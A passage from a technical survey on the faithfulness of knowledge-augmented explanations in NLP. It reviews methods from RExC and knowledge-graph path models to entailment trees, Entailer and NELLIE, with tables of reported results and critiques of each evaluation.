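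Random facts are also a weak comparison, because "Men are people" should be more useful for the bicycle example than an arbitrary fact, however the network uses it. The fact selector sees the whole input, so it could work out the label first and then pick facts that fit it, much like the dominant selector in a select-predict model.

RExC's written explanations passed both tests from Wiegreffe and colleagues, robustness equivalence and feature importance agreement, on all five of its tasks. Labels and explanations also held up to a similar degree when the researchers added noise to the selected facts instead of the input. Passing these tests is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, and ordinary T5 models without background knowledge had already passed the original tests.

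Neither the paper nor its appendices compare faithfulness with and without knowledge. Researchers could do this by running a test such as word insertion on two systems that are identical except that one lacks COMET. They could also replace "men are people" with a false fact at test time and see whether the explanation and the answer change together. Without such results, the evidence supports the claim that knowledge improves RExC's explanations and some of its answers, but not that it makes the explanations more faithful.

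*PINTO* tries to prevent the bypass through training. A language model with fixed weights writes out the background reasoning for a question, and a second model learns to answer with that text as context. The second model is also trained to be less confident when the text has been altered. The researchers found the resulting explanations more faithful than those of competing systems. This training encourages the second model to use the text, but, as with the faithfulness losses in UNIREX, the model may only learn to recognise altered text.

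### Outside knowledge and contradictory explanations

Background knowledge might also stop a model from contradicting itself. *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that stops at a traffic light and, when asked why, says the light is red. When a passenger words the question differently, the car says the light is green. Either the car's decision was faulty or at least one explanation misdescribes it. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (2019) had found many such contradictions in the best e-SNLI explanation model of its time.

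Jang and colleagues search for contradictions automatically. They turn a model's explanation into an opposing statement by adding or removing "not", swapping in an antonym from ConceptNet, or replacing the last noun with an unrelated one. A separate model then writes a new hypothesis that might prompt the opposing statement. If the tested model produces that statement when given this hypothesis and the original premise, its explanations are inconsistent.

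Given the premise "A man is riding his dirt bike through the air in the desert", the model WT5 labelled the hypothesis "A man is on a motorbike" as entailed and generated the explanation that a dirt bike is a motorbike. Given the same premise and the hypothesis "The man is riding a motorbike", it labelled the pair a contradiction and generated the explanation that a dirt bike is not a motorbike.

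Their remedy is to look up the premise's entities in ConceptNet, select one fact for each and add these facts to the input as sentences. In this case, the model was given the fact that a dirt bike is a motorcycle, along with two irrelevant facts about deserts and air. The additions changed one of its answers as well as its wording, so that it labelled both hypotheses as entailed and gave the same explanation for each.

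Across the models, the added facts prevented 58% of the contradictions that the search had found without them. But about 20% of the contradictions in the models with added facts were new, and the overall rates fell by less than 58%. On e-SNLI, the share of test examples with a contradiction fell from 12.88% to 11.45% for WT5, which was not statistically significant, and from 3.13% to 2.42% for another model, NILE. On CoS-E, all the rates were below 1% and the search found only 13 contradictory pairs for the original WT5, so the improvements there are based on very few cases.

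It is also unclear how the facts helped. In one example, the model stopped contradicting itself about a dog and a bird after receiving the fact that dogs are distinct from cats. Jang and colleagues suggest that it inferred a general difference between dogs and other animals. But any added sentence may shift a model's output enough to remove a particular contradiction, and they report no comparison with random facts that could rule this out. In a case that the method failed to fix, the model received the ConceptNet fact that feet have fingerprints, and it explained that waves lapping at a family's feet implied they were not at the beach.

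A model's explanations can contradict each other less often without being more faithful, and Jang and colleagues did not test faithfulness. If the explanations always describe a dirt bike as a motorbike, they are consistent even if the model labels the pairs by counting shared words. Explanations that people rate highly can also be inconsistent. On CoS-E, people rated WT5's explanations higher than those of an older model, CAGE (0.55 against 0.43), but the search found contradictions for more than twice as many of WT5's examples.

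### Estimating dependence on each piece of knowledge

Language models now often receive retrieved passages and intermediate notes along with a question, and much of this material overlaps or is irrelevant. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Dependency Estimation for Reliable Question Answering*, published in May 2026, measure how far an answer depends on each piece. They gave Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a recent open-weight model, about 11 pieces per question. These included Wikipedia passages, subquestions and reasoning notes that a language model had generated and, where the dataset supplied a text, sentences from it. They then removed some of the pieces and compared the answers:

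sensitivity = 0.4 × (fall in correctness) + 0.6 × (change in the answer).

The sensitivity is 1 if a correct answer becomes a different, wrong one, and 0 if the model gives the same answer in other words. Removing a whole passage usually leaves a normal-looking prompt, so this test is less open to the objection that deleting words makes the input look strange.

Removing pieces one at a time can miss dependence when two passages contain the same information. Tong and colleagues therefore removed various sets of pieces and trained an estimator, Knot, to predict the effect. Knot scores how strongly each piece covers each of 30 factors that it learns during training. For a removed set S, it combines the scores *a*ᵢ for a factor as

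coverage = 1 − Π (1 − aᵢ), multiplied over all pieces *i* in S.

If two passages each cover a factor with a score of 0.8, removing both gives a combined score of 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. Adding the scores would give 1.6 and count the shared information twice.

On 500 sampled questions, Knot's predictions of sensitivity were off by 0.206 on average. Estimates from removing one piece at a time were off by 0.394 and needed 13 calls to the model per question. A more thorough method, which averages over many combinations, was off by 0.272 and needed 193 calls. Knot needs no calls once trained, but it had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of sensitivity scores that the evaluation used.

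Removing pieces affected some tasks much more than others. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly with all the pieces available. After they removed some pieces, the model was still right in 86% of cases on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and in 76% on medical exam questions, but in only 30% on SQuAD, where the answer is in a supplied passage. The model can presumably answer many exam questions from what it learned in training, so an explanation that cites a supplied passage may describe something the model didn't need. The percentages are not typical of all removals, because the researchers favored informative ones when choosing which to keep.

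Removing every piece of supplied knowledge reduced accuracy on MMLU to 0.8%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The scoring counted refusals to answer as wrong, so this result does not show that the model needed the knowledge.

The sensitivity scores measure only behaviour, so they can show that an answer depends on a passage but not whether the model used the passage in the way an explanation describes. Tong and colleagues used the scores to look for likely errors rather than to score explanations, although their method could check whether the facts an explanation cites are the ones that affect the answer. They flagged answers that changed when the two most influential pieces were missing but that those two pieces alone did not support. Among the 10% of answers with the highest risk scores, 70% were wrong, compared with about 21% overall. These results all come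 from a single question-answering model.

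## Explaining answers with knowledge graph paths

RExC uses background knowledge as a list of separate facts. A knowledge graph also records how facts connect, so a system can explain an answer by showing a path of linked facts from the question to the answer. People can easily read the path and check each link. But the path is a faithful explanation only if the system used it to reach the answer.

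### A text encoder, a graph encoder and a path

*KagNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) combines language models such as BERT with ConceptNet to answer CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One question is where adults use glue sticks, and the choices include a classroom, an office and a desk drawer. For each choice, KagNet finds the ConceptNet concepts that the question and the choice mention. It then collects paths of up to three links that join a question concept to an answer concept, and discards paths with doubtful links.

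A text encoder turns the question and the choice into a vector, while a graph encoder computes a vector for every path. KagNet combines them using two sets of attention weights:

Rᵢⱼ = Σₖ αᵢⱼₖ pᵢⱼₖ,

g = Σᵢⱼ βᵢⱼ [Rᵢⱼ ; Tᵢⱼ].

Here pᵢⱼₖ is the vector for path *k* between question concept *i* and answer concept *j*. α is the weight of that path among all the paths joining the same two concepts, and β is the weight of the concept pair. T is a vector that KagNet computes from the text and the two concepts, and the semicolon concatenates the two vectors. A small network converts *g* into a score, and KagNet picks the choice with the highest score.

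The paths with the highest attention weights serve as the explanation. Lin and colleagues wrote that these weights make the model transparent and its inferences trustworthy. However, T does not depend on any path, so the small network could base its score on T alone, and the path with the highest α would still be displayed as the explanation.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*, developed a later model, MHGRN. Each layer of its graph encoder rebuilds a concept's vector from the paths that end at that concept, and the text vector determines how much each path counts. The final score uses the outputs of both encoders:

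score = f([h_text ; h_graph]).

Again, the path with the highest attention is the explanation. For example, in a question about a man who decides against printing his cards because he wants them to be more personal, the path is a single link, "print – antonym – handwritten". This path is a sensible reason for the answer, but the text vector also goes directly into the final step, so MHGRN could have chosen "handwritten" without using the path.

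The graph improves accuracy only slightly. KagNet raised BERT-Base from 53.3% to 56.2% on CommonsenseQA, and the larger BERT-Large from 55.8% to 57.2%. *JointLK* (2021) compares models that use RoBERTa-Large, a stronger text encoder, and reports 68.7% without a graph, 69.0% with KagNet and 71.1% with MHGRN. The explanation comes entirely from the graph, even though the text encoder alone can account for nearly all of the accuracy.

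### Altering every fact in the graph

If a model uses the facts in its graph as a person would, it should do worse when those facts stop making sense. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, using MHGRN and RN, a simpler model that also combines paths using attention. They trained each model with the real ConceptNet, froze its weights, altered every link in the graph and measured accuracy again.

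Four of the alterations follow simple rules. Swapping exchanges the relations of randomly chosen links. Replacement gives a link the relation that a separate model scores as least likely, so "child – at location – classroom" might become "child – made of – classroom". Rewiring connects a concept to one that was not its neighbour. Deletion removes all but ten links from the whole graph.

For the fifth alteration, the researchers trained a policy by reinforcement learning. The policy also replaces relations, choosing only from the least plausible ones, but it earns a reward when the frozen model answers correctly. On CommonsenseQA, it lowered the average plausibility of the links from 0.94 to about 0.32, on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenBookQA consists of elementary science questions. These are the accuracies, all with BERT-Base as the text encoder.

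| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA: RN | CommonsenseQA: MHGRN | OpenBookQA: RN | OpenBookQA: MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real graph | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped | 53.4 | 53.4 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Relations replaced | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Links rewired | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| All but ten links deleted | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Relations replaced by the learned policy | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
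| Graph vector set to zero | 53.1 | 54.0 | 64.8 | 66.4 |
| Separate model without a graph | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |

On OpenBookQA, no alteration made much difference. RN scored 66.8 with the real graph and 67.3 with the learned alteration, compared with 62.0 for a model with no graph. It also scored 66.8 with almost every link removed, so its advantage over the model with no graph can't depend on particular facts. More than half of that advantage remained when the researchers replaced the graph encoder's output with zeros. Training alongside a graph may have improved the rest of the model, much as explanation regularisation seems to help for reasons other than the content of the highlights.

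On CommonsenseQA, the simple alterations removed all or nearly all of the gain, while the learned alteration kept about half of it. RN scored 55.2 with the learned alteration, 56.9 with the real graph and 53.4 with no graph. The people who wrote CommonsenseQA started from ConceptNet's concepts and relations, which may explain why the real relations were more useful there.

The graph affected these models' answers on CommonsenseQA, since RN and MHGRN lost more than three points when the researchers swapped its relations. But a graph full of implausible statements preserved much of the benefit, so the graph did not have to affect answers through the meaning that people read in it. A displayed path can therefore misdescribe how the graph influenced the answer. In the question about the cards, the model still answered correctly after the learned policy changed the link to "print – not desires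 – handwritten", although a reader who saw the original link would assume that the model had used the contrast between printing and writing by hand.

The learned alteration is limited as evidence because the policy searched for changes that would preserve the model's performance. Its success shows that the model can perform well with some nonsensical graphs, but not that relations never matter. Rewarding the policy for right answers may also have led it to relations that look wrong to people but carry useful signals for the model. Raman and colleagues add that ConceptNet contains faulty relations, which alterations sometimes correct by chance.

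They also asked whether people find the paths convincing. They took 30 questions that MHGRN had answered correctly and retrieved the path with the highest attention for every answer choice. Three people rated whether each path made sense (readability) and whether it was relevant to the question and the choice (usability). These are the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Graph | CommonsenseQA: readability | CommonsenseQA: usability | OpenBookQA: readability | OpenBookQA: usability |
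|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real graph | 0.360 | 0.081 | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| Learned alteration | 0.353 | 0.115 | 0.199 | 0.100 |

The raters rarely judged even the paths from the real graph to be relevant, so these explanations were not plausible either. Some of the low usability may reflect the inclusion of paths to wrong choices, which are less likely to be relevant. The raters also agreed only slightly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so small differences such as that between 0.081 and 0.115 mean little.

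### Giving each question the wrong graph

In *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering*, Aglionby and Teufel (2022) used RoBERTa-Large as the text encoder and gave each question another question's graph. If the graph encoder did most of the reasoning, accuracy should fall to about chance, which is 20% on CommonsenseQA and 25% on OpenBookQA. They also tested QA-GNN, which adds the text vector to the graph as an extra node. For both models, they removed the text vector from the final step, then also froze the text encoder so that it could not learn the task. The table gives average accuracy over ten training runs.

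| Model | CommonsenseQA: own graph | CommonsenseQA: wrong graph | OpenBookQA: own graph | OpenBookQA: wrong graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHGRN | 69.7 | 69.1 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| Without text in the final step | 24.7 | 19.6 | 42.6 | 32.0 |
| Text encoder also frozen | 24.5 | 19.8 | 41.0 | 36.0 |
| QA-GNN | 70.3 | 69.7 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| Without text in the final step | 64.7 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| Text encoder also frozen | 30.5 | 19.5 | 40.7 | 25.3 |

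Wrong graphs did not significantly change the accuracy of either unmodified model. Aglionby and Teufel conclude that the graph encoder has minimal influence and that developers should not extract explanations from it. This conclusion is slightly stronger than their test supports, because they retrained the models for each condition. A model can learn to ignore useless graphs if it is trained on them, but may still use relevant graphs if it is trained on those. The result does show that the text encoder can answer about as accurately without useful graphs, so the answer need not depend on the displayed path.

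The modified models depend more on the graph, and Aglionby and Teufel regard their explanations as more faithful. But accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from about 70% to between 24% and 31% once the text encoder could no longer supply the answer. QA-GNN kept most of its accuracy until the researchers froze its text encoder, because the extra node let the text encoder pass its conclusions into the graph.

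A graph encoder may influence the answer without following paths. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *GNN is a Counter?* that a very simple network that counts graph features outperformed all existing graph encoders on both datasets. Lin and colleagues had already suggested that short, dense connections between question and answer could make a choice more plausible. If a model selects "office" because many links connect it to the question, the graph caused the answer, but no single path explains the choice.

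A 2025 Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Selective contrastive explanations using knowledge graphs for commonsense question answering*, compared faithful graph explanations from two models with minimal explanations that people had built for school science questions. The average normalised edit distance between them was 0.81, where 0 would mean identical graphs. The models relied on rather different facts from the ones people chose. However, the annotators agreed only moderately on which facts were necessary, with a kappa of 0.34, so the human explanations are a rough standard.

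### Training the graph encoder to agree with the full model

Zhai, Zubiaga and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering*, accept that explanations from these models are unreliable and try to repair them through training. They argue that an explanation from the graph encoder can represent the full model only if the graph encoder would give the same answer. Their fidelity measure removes the text encoder's contribution from the layers where text and graph meet, and counts how often the answer stays the same:

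fidelity = (questions on which the full model and the graph part choose the same answer) / (all questions).

They then add this disagreement to the training loss:

L = L_answer + λ · JS(P_full, P_graph).

L_answer is the usual loss for wrong answers. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how much the two sets of answer probabilities differ. JS is stricter than fidelity. If the full model gives "office" a probability of 0.9 and the graph part gives it 0.6, they choose the same answer, but minimizing the divergence still brings their probabilities closer together.

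The researchers applied this training to QA-GNN, MHGRN and GreaseLM, a model that exchanges information between text and graph in several layers. The test results were as follows:

| Model | CommonsenseQA: fidelity before → after | Accuracy before → after | OpenBookQA: fidelity before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 39.8 → 98.7 | 73.3 → 73.4 | 45.5 → 98.0 | 70.4 → 80.0 |
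| GreaseLM | 40.7 → 98.0 | 74.2 → 74.2 | 62.7 → 99.6 | 71.6 → 82.4 |
| MHGRN | 51.0 → 95.0 | 71.1 → 71.2 | 73.0 → 97.4 | 67.4 → 66.6 |

(In their discussion, Zhai and colleagues give 75.7 as QA-GNN's initial fidelity on CommonsenseQA, but only 39.8 fits the gain of 58.9 points that they report.)

Fidelity rose above 95% in almost every case, while accuracy improved greatly for two models on OpenBookQA and hardly at all on CommonsenseQA. The rise in fidelity is unsurprising because the loss rewards nearly the same thing that fidelity measures. Fidelity also measures only whether the answers match. Two parts of a model can agree on "office" for different reasons, and the loss rewards the graph part for matching the full model's answer by any means, including counting links. Agreement therefore does not show that a displayed path caused the answer.

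Zhai and colleagues provide better evidence in another experiment, where they removed concepts from the last graph layer, starting with those that had the most attention, and measured the fall in accuracy on CommonsenseQA. After they removed a tenth of the concepts, QA-GNN's accuracy fell by around 10% with the new training but barely changed without it. Removing concepts with high attention also lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. The trained models evidently depend more on their concept vectors, and attention gives some indication of which ones matter.

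Those vectors may still contain more than knowledge from the graph. On OpenBookQA, the trained QA-GNN was right 80.0% of the time and its graph part agreed with it on 98.0% of questions, so the graph part alone must have been right at least 78% of the time. In Aglionby and Teufel's experiment, QA-GNN reached only 40.7% when the text encoder could not learn the task. The new training may have made the graph encoder far better at using ConceptNet. But it may also have trained the concept vectors to encode results from the text encoder, which a path drawn through those concepts would not show. Giving the trained models wrong graphs, or altering the relations as Raman and colleagues did, would help distinguish these possibilities, but Zhai and colleagues report neither test.

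### Language models that write the path

More recent systems have a language model write the path in words. Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, divide the work into planning, retrieval and reasoning. Asked who Alice's child is, the model first writes a plan that consists only of relations: "married to", then "father of". A search program follows those relations from Alice and retrieves the path "Alice – married to – Bob – father of – Charlie". The model then reads the question and the retrieved paths and answers "Charlie". In symbols, with *q* for the question, *G* for the graph, *z* for a plan and *a* for the answer:

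P(a | q, G) = Σ_z P(a | q, z, G) · P(z | q).

To train the planner, the researchers take questions with known answers and find the shortest paths in the graph between the entities in each question and its answer. The planner learns to generate the relations on those paths. This teaches it which paths lead to answers, but the shortest path to a known answer is not necessarily a good reason for that answer.

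The planner may also write relations that do not exist in the graph. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, cite an analysis that found 33% hallucination errors in Reasoning on Graphs, and they prevent such errors by limiting what the model can write. Their system collects all the paths within a certain number of links of the question's entities and stores them as a prefix tree, which records every permissible continuation of a partly written path. A language model writes text in small units called tokens. At each step, the system multiplies the probability of a possible next token by

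C = 1 if the text so far, with that token added, begins a stored path, and 0 otherwise.

After "Alice – married to –", for example, the model can write only "Bob", even if it gave another name a higher probability. Once the path is complete, the system lifts the constraint and the model writes a tentative answer. The model produces several paths and answers this way, and a larger general-purpose model takes them all as input and gives the final answer.

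Both papers call this kind of reasoning faithful. In *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, "zero hallucination" means that every path the model writes exists in the graph. The prefix tree guarantees that the paths are grounded in this sense. The guarantee does not cover the tentative or final answer, because the models generate both without constraints and also see the question. Either model could recall the answer from its training and ignore the paths.

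The constraint may even make an explanation less faithful. A model that has memorized that Charlie is Alice's child cannot include that fact in the path. It must output a path from the graph, and it can choose one that ends at the answer it already favors, much as the dominant selector picks words to fit a label.

A grounded path may also fail to support the answer. Charlie could be Bob's child from an earlier marriage, in which case every link in the path is true but Alice is not Charlie's mother. Constrained generation ensures only that the path exists in the graph, so we have to check separately whether the path justifies the answer and whether the model used it.

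Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, develop a theory of such paths and explicitly treat them as output, not as a view of the model's hidden computation. One of their examples asks when the team whose mascot is Lou Seal last won the World Series. A supported path leads from Lou Seal to the San Francisco Giants and then to their 2014 title. A model could also reach 2014 through the wrong team, and checking only the answer would miss the error.

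They also prove a limit on strict constraints. Suppose that a link is missing from the graph, and that the graph would look exactly the same whether the missing fact was true or false. A rule that consults only the graph must treat the claim identically in both cases. It will therefore either reject some true claims or accept some false ones, however good the search is. Li and Song's alternative lowers the probability of unsupported paths without forbidding them:

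new probability ∝ p · e^(−λE),

where *p* is the model's original probability for a path, *E* is larger the less support the path has in the graph, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a model gives an unsupported path 0.6 and a supported one 0.4, with E = 1 and E = 0 and λ = 1, the new probabilities are about 0.36 and 0.64. A strict constraint would make them 0 and 1. The softer rule protects true claims that the graph lacks, but it too concerns what the model writes and not how it reached its answer.

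### Separating the graph from the model's memory

*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, August 2026) introduced a metric that records where each answer came from. One of its example questions is which American directors have worked with winners of the Best Actor Oscar. Earlier systems use the knowledge graph to find the directors but rely on the language model's memory for their nationality, so they may wrongly include the British director Tom Hooper. The paper's system, CCoR, builds one chain of relations from the award to its winners and on to the directors, and another from the directors to their nationality. It then combines the chains into a database query that retrieves the answer from the graph.

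If CCoR cannot build the nationality chain, it has the language model filter the list of directors from memory. If it cannot build even the main chain, the language model answers the whole question from memory. The Knowledge-Grounded Rate (KGR) gives each answer a weight *w* and averages over *N* questions:

KGR = (1/N) Σ wᵢ,

where *w* is 1 if the answer comes entirely from the graph, 0.5 if the graph supplies only part of what is needed, and 0 if the answer comes from the model's memory. If six of ten answers come from the graph, two partly from it and two from memory, the rate is (6 + 1)/10, or 70%.

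The researchers compared CCoR with two earlier systems, ToG and PoG, which explore the graph entity by entity, and with a language model that reasons step by step without a graph. All used GPT-4.1-mini. Most WebQSP questions are simple, while CWQ has more that require several links or extra conditions.

| System | WebQSP: F1 | WebQSP: KGR | CWQ: F1 | CWQ: KGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 46.4 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |
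| ToG | 57.5 | 56.5 | 41.2 | 30.3 |
| PoG | 64.0 | 63.3 | 42.2 | 37.1 |
| CCoR | 78.0 | 90.4 | 57.8 | 69.1 |

On 500 CWQ questions with explicit conditions, PoG had a KGR of 36.4 and CCoR had a KGR of 61.9, which rose to 77.3 with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. On the full CWQ test, removing the chain that checks conditions lowered CCoR's KGR from 69.1 to 49.8 and its F1 from 57.8 to 52.0. Part of the drop in KGR comes from the scoring, because an answer that the language model has filtered from memory can earn at most 0.5.

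The same KGR can also result from very different mixtures of answers. A KGR of 69.1 could mean that about 69% of answers came from the graph and the rest from memory, or that 38% came from the graph and 62% partly from it. Liu and colleagues multiply KGR by F1 to get Faithful-F1, which is 39.9 for CCoR on CWQ. But we can't tell from the product of two averages whether the grounded answers were the correct ones. If a system answered half the questions from the graph, all incorrectly, and half from memory, all correctly, it would still have a Faithful-F1 of 25.

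KGR measures how far answers depend on the graph, not whether explanations are faithful. A system that answered from memory and said so would explain itself faithfully but score zero. The answers that earn full weight have an advantage over those of Reasoning on Graphs and graph-constrained decoding, because the database computes them from the query and the language model cannot bypass this step. The query is therefore a faithful explanation of how the graph produced the answer, as a matching rule is in RuleChef. It does not explain why the language model chose the relations in the query. If the model chose the wrong ones, the database will return a fully grounded answer to a different question.

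## Composing an explanation from written facts

The links in a knowledge graph suit a fact like "Bob is the father of Charlie" better than a general rule like "a plant once lived wherever its fossils are found", so researchers have also collected facts as ordinary sentences and built systems that combine several of them into an explanation. Some systems are given the answer and compose an explanation for it. Others choose the answer by comparing the explanations they can find, and only in these systems can the explanation affect the answer.

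### From a list of facts to a tree

In *WorldTree*, Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues (2018) wrote explanations for 1,680 questions from American elementary school science exams, and had to decide how much detail to include. One question asks which characteristic would best help a tree survive a forest fire, and the answer is thick bark. A teacher may need to hear only that bark is a protective covering. A pupil may also need to hear that thicker objects resist damage better, and a five-year-old may need to hear that fire harms trees as well. The researchers aimed for even more detail because they wanted systems to learn from explanations that left little unstated.

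*WorldTree V2* (Xie, Thiem and colleagues, 2020) extended the collection to about 5,100 questions and 9,216 facts in 66 tables. Each table holds one kind of fact, such as what things are made of, and each row also reads as a sentence. An explanation combines about six facts on average and 16 at most. Some facts state the scientific principle, some connect it to the example in the question, and some only link different wordings, such as "slow down" and "decrease speed".

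One question says that petrified palm trees lie in rock near glaciers and asks what this is evidence of. The correct answer is that the climate in the area was once tropical. The explanation consists of seven facts, slightly reworded here:

1. Petrified plants are a kind of fossil.
2. If a place contains fossils of an animal or plant, that animal or plant used to live there.
3. Climate is the usual weather in a location.
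4. Palms usually grow in the tropics.
5. Every tree is a plant.
6. "Tropical" describes a type of climate.
7. "Place", "location" and "area" mean the same thing.

The list doesn't show how the facts lead to the answer. EntailmentBank, the dataset that Dalvi and colleagues built largely from WorldTree's facts, adds this for 1,840 questions. An annotator needed about 20 minutes per tree. A tree for the palm question could have three steps:

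- The question mentions petrified palm trees in the area. With facts 5 and 1, it follows that the area contains fossils of palm trees.
- With facts 2 and 7, it follows that palm trees used to live in the area.
- With facts 4 and 6, it follows that the climate in the area was once tropical.

Fact 3 is unnecessary, which is hard to notice in the list. The last step is not a strict deduction, because palms only "usually" grow in the tropics. EntailmentBank allows such steps because a conclusion only has to be one that a person would typically draw. Half of its trees have one or two steps, and the largest has 17.

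### Writing a tree for a given answer

Dalvi and colleagues trained 11-billion-parameter versions of T5 to write these trees as text. The model receives the question, the correct answer, a sentence that combines the two (the hypothesis) and numbered facts. For the palm question, one step of its output might be "sent2 & int1 -> int2: Palm trees used to live in the area", where "int1" is the conclusion of an earlier step.

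The researchers varied how much help the model got in finding the facts. A tree counted as perfect only if its facts, steps and intermediate conclusions all matched the annotator's tree.

| Facts supplied to the model | All facts right | All steps right | Perfect trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the needed facts | 89.4% | 38.2% | 35.3% |
| The needed facts among distractors | 48.8% | 27.7% | 25.6% |
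| 25 facts retrieved from the whole collection | 3.8% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Distractors lowered scores moderately, but scores fell drastically when the system had to find the facts itself. Retrieval found only 66.1% of the needed facts on average, and a tree cannot be perfect if even one is missing.

The scores also understate how many trees are valid. When the researchers judged 50 trees from the easiest condition by hand, they accepted 58%, while little more than a third passed the automatic comparison. The model had often split one of the annotator's steps into two.

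These trees are strictly post-hoc explanations, because the model receives the answer as part of its input. For example, one question asked whether a person can see someone in a dark room, and the model was given the correct answer, "no". It selected the right facts but concluded in one step that the person outside can see the person in the dark room. If the model had been using the tree to decide, this step would have supported the opposite answer.

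### Different facts for the same answer

A single reference tree is an even poorer standard when a system may choose among thousands of facts. Jansen and colleagues (2021) give the example of a question about what is likely to happen after people clear trees from land. The answer is soil erosion. WorldTree's reference explanation consists of the facts that roots are part of a plant, that plant roots inhibit erosion, and that removing an inhibitor lets a process happen. A model instead selected the facts that tree roots decrease soil erosion and that erosion increases with deforestation. This explanation is good, but it scored zero because it shares no facts with the reference.

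Researchers had experienced science teachers rate 126,000 pairs of questions and facts from "irrelevant" to "core". The teachers found about 18 relevant facts per question that the reference explanation did not include. The researchers then checked three models' explanations for 50 questions by hand. They checked for relevance, the share of facts that bear on the question, and completeness, the share of explanations without a significant gap.

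| Model | Relevance: automatic | Relevance: by hand | Completeness: automatic | Completeness: by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text generator | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Fact ranker | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Hand-written fact patterns | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

The automatic scores missed at least half of the complete explanations for every model. On these scores, the fact patterns produced twice as many complete explanations as the text generator, but people judged the two equally good. The automatic relevance scores used the teachers' ratings but were still too low, because the models also chose facts that no teacher had rated. One of the researchers made most of the completeness judgements, though a teacher's judgements agreed with them 89% of the time.

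A low match with human-written explanations is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is implausible. But even a valid derivation does not always explain the fact it derives. In *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, Valentino and Freitas (2022) use a standard example from philosophy, in which we can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow and the position of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. They argue that a scientific explanation must also cite causes and show how the event fits a wider pattern. An entailment tree can be valid without citing causes or showing such a pattern.

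### Choosing the answer by its proof

*Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) uses the trees to choose an answer. The system turns each answer option into a hypothesis and searches backwards for premises that would support it, then for premises that would support those. It picks the option with the best proof. "Proof" is meant loosely, because the steps are again ones that a person would typically accept.

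A single T5 model with 11 billion parameters does three jobs. Given the hypothesis "A paperclip is made of metal", it proposes premises such as "A paperclip is made of steel" and "Steel is a metal". It scores how likely each premise is to be true, and it scores whether the premises together support the hypothesis. The system discards proposals that the model itself scores as false or invalid. The score of a one-step proof of a hypothesis H from premises p₁, p₂, … is

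proof score = s_d(p₁) · s_d(p₂) · … · s_e,

where s_d is the model's direct score for a premise and s_e is its score for the step. In the paperclip example, the model gives the first premise 0.995 and the step 0.998. If it also gives the second premise 0.995, the proof scores 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.998, or about 0.99.

Entailer then tries to prove each premise in the same way. It keeps a proof only if it scores higher than the model's direct score for the truth of that premise. For example, suppose the model gives "A suit of armour conducts electricity" a direct score of 0.60, but gives "A suit of armour is made of metal" 0.98, "Metals conduct electricity" 0.97 and the step from these to the conclusion 0.98. The proof scores 0.93, so Entailer keeps it. The search stops at a statement when no proof scores higher than its direct score, or after three levels.

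To teach the model to reject bad proofs, the researchers had an early version generate proofs for wrong answers. One such proof concluded that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. Crowdworkers judged the truth of the premises separately from the validity of the step, so the model could learn that a step can be valid even when a premise is false.

The best version of Entailer answered 75.2% of OpenBookQA questions and 75.4% of QuaRTz questions correctly without further training on either dataset. When the same model scored the hypotheses directly, without proofs, it got 75.2% and 74.1%. Choosing by proof therefore did not reduce accuracy, but a question with four options took about six minutes. The paper also cites PaLM, a far larger model that reached 91.0% on OpenBookQA with worked examples.

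For 100 correctly answered questions, annotators said that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's proofs, compared with 34% of explanations from Macaw, a question-answering system that writes free-text explanations. When they compared the two systems' explanations for the same question, they preferred Entailer's in 57% of cases and Macaw's in 23%.

The researchers also examined 51 OpenBookQA questions that Entailer got wrong and direct scoring got right. A false belief caused 33% of these errors, and 20% came from faulty questions. The remaining 47% were errors of reasoning. In one proof, the conclusion that cooking requires a fire rested on the premises that cooking requires heat and fire can supply heat, but heat can also come from other sources. The most common reasoning error, at 20% of the total, was a proof with a premise that nearly repeated the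 hypothesis.

### Stopping only at written facts

Entailer's proofs end in statements that the model rates as true, so they can depend on false statements that no person wrote. *NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022) requires every branch of a proof to end in a sentence from a written collection, here WorldTree, or in information from the question.

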